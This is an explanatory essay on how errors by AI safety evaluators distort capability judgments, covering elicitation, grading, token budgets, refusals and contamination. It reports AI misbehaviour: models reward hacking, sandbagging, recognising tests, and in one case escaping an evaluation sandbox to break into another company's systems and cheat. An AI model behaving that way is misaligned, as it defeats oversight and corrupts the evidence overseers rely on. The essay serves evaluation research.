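# How AI evaluators introduce error into safety judgments

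## What a safety test can show and where the evaluator can go wrong

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff usually run safety evaluations, which are tests that provide evidence about whether the model could help someone do serious harm. Many of these tests look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable such harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. Several large developers have published policies that require them to put stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of ability. A testing mistake can therefore lead to the wrong decision about what the public gets to use and under what protection.

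Developers' own teams do much of this testing. Government institutes also do it, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Non-profits and other independent groups also take part. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) can finish unaided, Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance, and Transluce builds tools for examining what models do during tests.

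### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that these can differ, as when a model obediently helps a criminal or breaks rules while trying to be useful.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they used a standard formula from the statistics of examinations, in which the chance of success on a task is

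P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A model can have too much or too little of a propensity, however, so for propensities the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one. The result is a hill-shaped curve, with success likely only between a lower and an upper limit. One of the paper's examples offers a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average, at $15. A reckless model picks the 1% chance and a timid one picks the sure $10, so both get the question wrong even if both can calculate the averages. An evaluator cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether ability or propensity was at fault.

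### One test from threat model to release

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a new model would make computer crime easier. The case and its numbers are invented, but the design follows the one for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

The team begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and to what target. It chooses a technically trained person with no security background who wants to break into a water company's control software. The AI model reaches the danger level if it raises this person's skills to those of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that is useless for those is unlikely to be a worry elsewhere. The team can err here by leaving out threats, since some attack methods are secret for national security reasons and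 AI may make possible attacks unlike any on record.

The team can't attack a real water company as a test, so it needs proxy tasks. It picks 40 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The challenges may represent the real attack poorly. Their solutions may already be on the internet, which could lead to contamination, where the model gets answer information by a route other than the ability under test. A team whose employer wants to release the model may also drift towards tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this hazard among their "defeaters", the ways in which a safety argument can fail.

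The team next sets up the harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. They give the model a command line, a programming environment and a fixed computing budget. At this stage they also do elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance the model can give. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. A poorly written prompt can also make a capable model fail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which fits the set-up to those questions and can make a model look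 better than it is.

Grading looks simple here because a program compares the submitted string with the correct one. Written answers would need a human grader or a model grader (an AI model that scores another model's answers), and either can fail good work or pass bad work.

The model solves 12 of the 40 challenges. Apprentices who took the same test averaged 16, and the team concludes that the model is below apprentice level. The data do not support that conclusion, because a standard 95% interval around 12 out of 40 runs from about 18% to 45%, which includes the apprentices' average of 40%.

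The developer then publishes a system card, its account of the testing and the risks it sees. The card reports the 30% score but omits a trial with a better harness in which the model solved 17. Managers read "below threshold" and approve the release with ordinary safeguards. The error at this last step is treating a narrow result as a general one, which commercial pressure encourages.

### False reassurance and false alarm

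If the model could in fact have lifted the novice to apprentice level, the developer has made an error of false reassurance, which means judging a system safer or less capable than it is. A false alarm means judging it more dangerous or more capable than it is. False reassurance can put a harmful tool into circulation. The harms of a false alarm are easier to overlook: delayed releases, safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users, and perhaps less attention when the next alarm is real.

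The same grading fault can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the kind of test. Suppose a grader is too lenient. On a test of hacking skill, it passes exploits that would not work, so the score is too high and the model looks too dangerous. In a refusal test, evaluators send harmful requests and count how many the model turns down. If the lenient grader counts as refusals some answers that open with an apology but then give instructions, the score is again too high, but the model looks too safe.

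Even accurate scores mislead when used alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's knowledge from its resistance to harmful requests. According to *FUSE*, a knowledge score alone overstates risk because a model may refuse to share the hazardous facts it has learned, while a refusal rate alone understates risk because a model may refuse most requests but give usable help on the few it answers.

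### Model behaviour and evaluator error

Some distortions in test results come from the model being tested. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. In sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms. In evaluation awareness, a model recognizes that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. All three are facts about the model, and often important ones. The evaluator's error is failing to check whether they affected the score.

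In late 2025, CAISI searched its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what models did, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had received full credit for a task it completed by a shortcut. The task was to exploit a particular software flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. It received full credit because the evaluators had used a grading program that accepted any cause of the crash.

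Human review can change a test result substantially. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 initially gave a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that the model could be expected to succeed at a set rate on tasks that take a person that long. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found reward hacking among the successes, and the estimate without those cases fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test, and an evaluator can do little more than publish both findings, as Apollo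 did.

The two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The evaluators were responsible for the weak containment that let the models escape. The cheating makes any score on the set tasks suspect, but the break-in itself demonstrated hacking skill, probably better than the tasks could have.

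Evaluators cannot always detect sandbagging by looking harder. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a theoretical argument that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. If that is right, even careful evaluators will miss some sandbagging, and it would be unfair to call every miss an error. It is still an error to report that a model lacks an ability without adding that the claim assumes the model's cooperation.

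When a model refuses a task, the test doesn't show whether it could have done it. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 hacking challenges three times each, for 117 attempts per model, and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, solved the other 11 and scored 9.4%, far below the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra at 65.8%. That ranking is close to meaningless as a measure of hacking ability. Excluding refusals would give Sol a perfect score, which is hardly better, because the attempts it didn't refuse may not be typical. The paper reports the refusal counts beside the scores and states that Fable's zero is not evidence of zero capability.

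The refusals came from the model or its provider's filters, so the evaluator would have been wrong to read the zero as "cannot hack". The zero is some evidence that the safeguards work, but only against someone who asks plainly and gives up at the first refusal. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated break-ins, instead reruns refused tasks and leaves refusals out of the capability score. That worked with 6 refusals in 648 runs, but it wouldn't help with a model that always refuses. Evaluators would then need to test a version without the safeguards, which CAISI's agreements allow for.

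Evaluators may not notice that a model has refused. A team mostly from UK AISI, with members from CAISI and METR, read some of the transcripts after agents scored unexpectedly low on 40 hacking challenges. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few cases and missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

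### From "it did not" to "it is safe to release"

The most consequential use of a test is to argue from a model's failure at a task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take action if it can. If it can't, people tend to assume that the model lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that this assumption usually goes unstated. The full argument needs at least six premises.

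1. The recorded failures are real failures. Faulty grading, broken tasks and refusals scored as inability all attack this, and in a small sample chance can too.
2. The evaluators drew out the best the model can do. Weak elicitation, unlucky prompt wording and sandbagging undermine it.
3. A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at the real thing. Unrepresentative tasks, weak human baselines and badly placed thresholds threaten this step.
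4. The threat model covers every serious route to harm. Here the danger is a route that nobody thought of.
5. The model will be no more capable in use than it was in the test. Better tools and harnesses built after release can falsify this.
6. The remaining risk is acceptable. Commercial pressure bears hardest on this judgment, and selective reporting can hide a failure of any earlier premise from the people who make it.

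Contamination is not on the list because it mostly raises capability scores, which makes the opposite inference, from "it passed" to "it can do this", less reliable. But on a test of good behaviour, a model that has already seen the questions may look safer than it is.

Barnett and Thiergart focus on elicitation, proxy tasks and threat models. They argue that a proxy task can support a claim of safety only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. This condition is hard to meet. In the water company example, if the model can write an email that persuades an engineer to hand over a password, the novice may never need to exploit a software flaw, so 40 failed challenges are weak evidence that the model is safe.

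Barnett and Thiergart judge the premises easier to defend for misuse than for autonomous AI. For misuse, evaluators need only draw out more of the model's abilities than human attackers could, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that evaluators have done so.

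A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that tests set a lower bound on ability and never an upper one. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in an early benchmark and 71% on a first attempt once other researchers had built a better harness. The claim that tests cannot set an upper bound holds up well, but the claim about the lower bound needs a qualification, because it treats a success as conclusive and CAISI's crashed server shows that a pass can also be false. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) documents both false passes and false fails, and concludes that evaluators have to read the transcripts before trusting any result.

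Goemans and colleagues are more hopeful about arguing from inability. They would set thresholds low enough to leave a margin for undiscovered abilities, and watch for new kinds of attack after release. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can say how large that margin has to be. A rough estimate seems possible for misuse by amateurs, whose resources are limited, but nobody has one for a model that may be hiding what it can do.

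Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions, where it is safe to do so, and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators be able to halt development if the justification falls short. They also think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the power to halt development would stop a good deal of work. Someone who objects to that can still accept that developers should publish and justify their assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more graduated standard, in which the evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are.

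Google DeepMind has written down the premises of its safety argument more fully than most developers, which allowed outsiders to examine them. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, held that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. To do so, a model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked the required abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they dispute the need for stealth by citing two accidents: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Only the CrowdStrike accident clearly meets the reviewers'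 definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion. But one example is enough to show that a single change pushed through a privileged channel can cause severe harm without stealth, and further tests of Gemini's stealth would not answer that objection.

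## How weak elicitation understates what a model can do

Under-elicitation is the gap between the score an evaluator measures and the performance a realistic user or attacker could get from the same model. It leads to false reassurance and is hard to spot, because a low score looks the same whether the model or the set-up was weak.

The gap between a model's measured and actual abilities can be very large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes hacking tests on which Meta measured a score of 5% and other researchers, using better elicitation, got 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta was wrong to think its tests had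 ruled out the danger.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause is a missing tool. A model without a command line can't run the exploit it writes, read the error message and try again. Real users would soon fix this, along with other problems that Stein-Perlman reports from companies' tests, such as a model that gives up too early or puts its answer in the wrong format.

A poor harness is harder to notice. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman presumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, so the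 case is only suggestive.

Evaluators may also allow too few attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model got one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Most tests limit costs by capping the number of turns, the running time or the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A run can also end early because the model submits a wrong answer and gets no second chance. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit again, average scores on five benchmarks rose by 6 to 17 percentage points.

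Evaluators widen the gap between measured and actual ability when they score refusals as failures, as with the model that refused all 117 hacking attempts and got zero. They also widen it when they skip fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the task). Someone who steals a model, or downloads one its developer has published, can fine-tune it, so a score from prompting alone may understate what that person could do with it.

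Anthropic has admitted to some of these faults. In 2024 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, and reviewed how well it had followed the old version. According to the text on ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of company policies, Anthropic wrote that it had run some evaluations without basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. Both are among the easiest elicitation techniques to use. Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the best one, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to reason step by step before it answers.

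Anthropic had also said that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. One of its employees corrected this in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to carry them across. This defence is fair when the distance is large, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds, and it requires some idea of how much the missing techniques would have added.

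### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack on 2% of its tries, which sounds reassuring. If every try has the same chance of success p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that all of k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in ten tries, slightly better than even in 35, and about 87% in 100. An evaluator who ran the task only five times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

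Even for strong models, the average success rate can differ a good deal from the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average across ten long attack scenarios, and at least once in nine of them. The average matters to someone who needs the model to work every time, but an attacker who can keep trying cares more about whether it ever succeeds. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher.

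The formula gives too high an answer when the chance of success varies between tasks. For a model that averages 2% on a single try, it predicts that a hundred tries at each task would solve 87% of the tasks. But if the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others, a hundred tries would still solve only 2%. If it has a 4% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, a hundred tries would solve about 49% of all the tasks. Evaluators can avoid this error by applying the formula to each task separately and then averaging the results.

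Retries within a single run are not independent, since the model can see its earlier answers and tends to stick to them. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Where the models got no feedback on their answers, 92 to 100% of runs on three of the benchmarks ended that way. Starting fresh can help, but how much depends on the task. Dividing a fixed token budget among ten separate runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the six models did worse than with one long run.

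Real targets can spoil independence too. A company that notices the first failed break-in may block the second.

Success rates also don't account for cost. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) puts the average cost of a hacking run capped at 50 million tokens at around $10. At that price, a 2% success rate means about $500 per success, which many criminals could afford. A model that succeeded every time at $1,000 a run would look fifty times more capable by success rate, but each success would cost twice as much.

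Cost per success can also help evaluators choose a token budget. When the budget is tiny, almost no runs succeed, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as runs become long enough to finish, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guess at where an attacker trying to limit spending would stop, but some of the hardest tasks may be solvable only with a larger budget.

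The benefit of repeated attempts depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone with a hundred AI-written laboratory protocols, two of them correct, can't easily tell which two, and testing each one takes time, materials and skill. Repeated attempts therefore help much more with computer crime than with biology.

### What larger budgets and better harnesses revealed

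The clearest evidence on token budgets comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to OpenAI, raising the budget in AISI's range tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

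With a low token cap, evaluators would have missed the most important result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the whole attack was beyond current AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

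AISI found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks in its work with Irregular. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore gained about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but took five times as many additional tokens. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate exact success rates.

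A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A small budget therefore lowers a model's estimated time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects forecasts, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

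But hacking may be unusual. McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at UK AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks from other fields. They gave each model five runs per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five runs without. They compared scores at the budgets published tests usually allow with scores at much larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
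|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even with a budget about 600 times larger. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, small budgets understate ability most on tests of hacking, programming and mathematics, and written tests of biological knowledge may behave more like HealthBench. This is a guess, because the study included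 no biology tests. The two largest gains it measured are also rough estimates, because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

More tokens are of little use if the harness can't manage them. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more. Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the model can continue without losing track. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, and concluded that a harness without it would understate what some models can do. UK AISI also used compaction in its hacking tests with 50 million tokens, so its results depend on both the token budget and the harness. AISI says it can't precisely separate the effect of the harness design from the models' own ability. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run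 at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, reasoning that users will have access to at least that much.

The newest range results are harder to attribute to weak elicitation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Better elicitation could not raise that score, but Sol's zero could reflect either a real lack of skill or a set-up that didn't suit it.

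Uneven elicitation can also distort comparisons between models. In another round of range tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI had not tuned the tests for the open models and may have slightly underestimated them. The true lag could therefore be shorter, which would give defenders less time to prepare.

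### How researchers test elicitation methods

Evaluators usually cannot tell how close an elicitation method came to a model's true ability, because they do not know what that ability is. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. They train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and researchers then try to reach that score without the password.

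Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the ability. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This also often worked, but less reliably.

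Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they used circuit-breaking to train models whose internal processing is disrupted whenever the password is absent. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means changing a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true ability of both kinds of model and steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They also found signs that combining techniques helps, and recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

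A newer experiment makes that recommendation look too simple. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested both kinds of locked model, using versions that Hofstätter and colleagues had built from two Mistral models. One of the Mistral models was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after prompting with five solved examples, after light fine-tuning that adjusts few parameters, and after full fine-tuning.

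| Locked model | Five examples in the prompt | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

Prompting did far better on the password-locked models, and fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken ones, though only slightly on the last. An evaluator who used any one of these methods throughout would have understated at least one model's performance by about 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning was also erratic, and on the first model in the table, full fine-tuning had a spread of about 17 points across five trials. The small number of training examples may explain some of this, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is a poor method in general, but a single attempt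 at it isn't a safe basis for calling a model incapable. Trying several methods and repeating the unstable ones is a better policy than searching for the best one.

A prompting technique can even lower a model's score. In a separate part of the study, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted ordinary models to underperform. Giving the models five solved examples then raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test by 46 points, to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9 points.

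Password-locked models are only stand-ins for models that underperform for reasons of their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team looked for underperformance in ten models, warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit. Its sample was also too small for statistical guarantees. Still, if a method fails on a password-locked model, evaluators have good reason to distrust it on harder ones.

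### Whether elicitation can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart hold that no test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a more detailed answer by separating two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might perform if something in its everyday inputs unlocks behaviour that did not appear in the tests.

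For the first purpose, testers stand in for the attackers. Redwood gives the example of a test team with 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the terrorists who might act alone and are probably more skilled. Both sides can read the same published research. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist is unlikely to manage it.

This sets a limit only for the attackers compared and the methods available at the time. A hundred contractors would be a poor stand-in for a government. Methods also improve after the test. A developer that keeps the model secure on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the results get worse. A developer loses that option once it publishes the model, and Redwood doubts that any team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. A small group of attackers may also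 find, by luck, a trick that a larger and better team missed.

The second purpose is harder to achieve. Developers usually fine-tune the model on one set of dangerous tasks and then test it on another. They reason that a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, and that training would correct the underperformance there. Redwood finds problems with both steps.

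Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. One test task measures whether the model can collude with other AI systems. A model that underperforms only on collusion would do its best on all five training tasks, so training would have nothing to correct. This would be much less likely with thousands of varied tasks, but developers don't have that many realistic dangerous tasks.

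Even when the right task is in the training set, training can only correct underperformance if the people running it know what good performance looks like. Models may do best with methods that no human would choose. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning lets a model discover its own methods, but there may be too many to try, and the model might avoid the good ones.

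Developers could check the whole procedure on locked models, as in the experiments above. Redwood points out two limits. Researchers designed all these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform on its own might work differently. The experiments also can only check for abilities the researchers already know the model has, since they need the true score to tell whether a method has recovered it.

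Neither kind of elicitation gives a true upper limit. Human-bounding tests can support a qualified claim, such as that amateurs with a few thousand dollars are unlikely to get working attacks from this model within the next six months, which is often what a release decision needs. Generalization-bounding tests can't support a comparably firm claim, because nobody can compare the testers' skill with what the model might do in circumstances they didn't foresee. Redwood nevertheless thinks companies can use simplified versions of these arguments for now, provided they state their simplifications and justify them well.

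### How much elicitation is too much

Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. OpenAI warns that testing safeguards with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is, and capability tests carry the same risk. Given enough independent tries, a model with even a tiny chance of success on each will almost certainly succeed at least once. If regulators treated every such success as a dangerous capability, they would restrict models that no real attacker has the resources to misuse.

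Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by recording when each success occurred. The log of a 100-million-token run then shows whether the model had already succeeded by 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues plot the score at every budget up to the cap, so a reader who thinks 100 million tokens is unrealistic can look up the score at 10 million. Nobody can work out from a short run what a longer one would have achieved, which is a strong reason to test with large budgets and argue afterwards about which part of the curve matters.

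That argument depends on the threat model. UK AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers) and their access to computing power. Suppose a novice who wants to break into a water company's control software has $1,000, enough for 100 runs at $10 each, and each run has a 2% chance of success. If the novice can practise on a copy of the software, the chance of finding at least one attack that works is about 87%. If the only target is the live system and the company shuts the intruder out after five failures, the chance is about 10%. If any water company will do, one attempt on each of 100 companies would produce two break-ins on average. The evaluator measured the same 2% in every case, so the threat model has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and against which targets.

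Evaluators should also account for the attacker's skill. A novice may be unable to build a good harness but can download one, so evaluators should assume attackers have the best publicly available tools. They should include custom harnesses and fine-tuning in the threat model when the attacker is a government or a well-funded gang, or when anyone can download the model.

Some generous test conditions would overstate what almost any attacker could do. In the hacking tests, AISI told models whether they had succeeded, which is realistic because a hacker would find out anyway. Such feedback is much less realistic for open-ended expert advice. McFadyen and colleagues normally scored a model on the best answer it gave in a run. In the runs without feedback, they also tried scoring only the first or the last answer, and results fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where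 models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best-answer score therefore overstates the help available to a user who can't tell which answer is better.

Fine-tuning may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. Redwood suggests that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn some narrow forms of evading safety tests if trained on exactly that task. Evaluators can reduce this risk by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then they are more likely to miss a real ability, and no degree of similarity avoids both errors. Whether the skill was taught or already there matters less when the threat is someone with a copy of the model, since that person could also teach it the skill.

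An easy test environment can also cause a false alarm, whatever the budget. Thesis9 reports that an error in the set-up of the Zero Energy test gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's range for Mythos Preview had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reached the same limited conclusion about the Chinese model Kimi K3 after it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. One success in ten is enough to support that claim because an attacker facing a weakly defended network can usually try again.

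The right budget also changes over time. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford attacks that are too expensive today. Evaluators therefore need to test with a somewhat larger budget than their chosen attacker has now, and how much larger depends on how long the result has to hold. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers and retests it every six months needs only a small margin. A developer that publishes the model needs a much larger one, because attackers will still have their copies when the same run costs a tenth as much.

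## How contamination distorts scores

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas weak elicitation makes it look less capable. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination relative to the ability the evaluator claims to measure, so the same knowledge can contaminate one test but not another.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to exploit a software flaw, and the model has already read a published report on that flaw. Having read the report is part of the ability being tested if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can help people use published exploits. But the model's success doesn't show that it can find unreported flaws, because the report had already described this one.

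### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, ordered so that each type remains after the usual fix for the one before it. Most of their examples come from medicine and mathematics, but an invented hacking test shows the same progression. In this example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit unfamiliar software flaws, and improves the test each time they find a problem with it.

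The evaluator starts with published challenges from hacking competitions. Competitors have posted their solutions online, and the model's training data included them. This is direct contamination, which also covers cases where the training data contained only a paraphrase or translation of the question. Evaluators can avoid it by writing new challenges and keeping them private.

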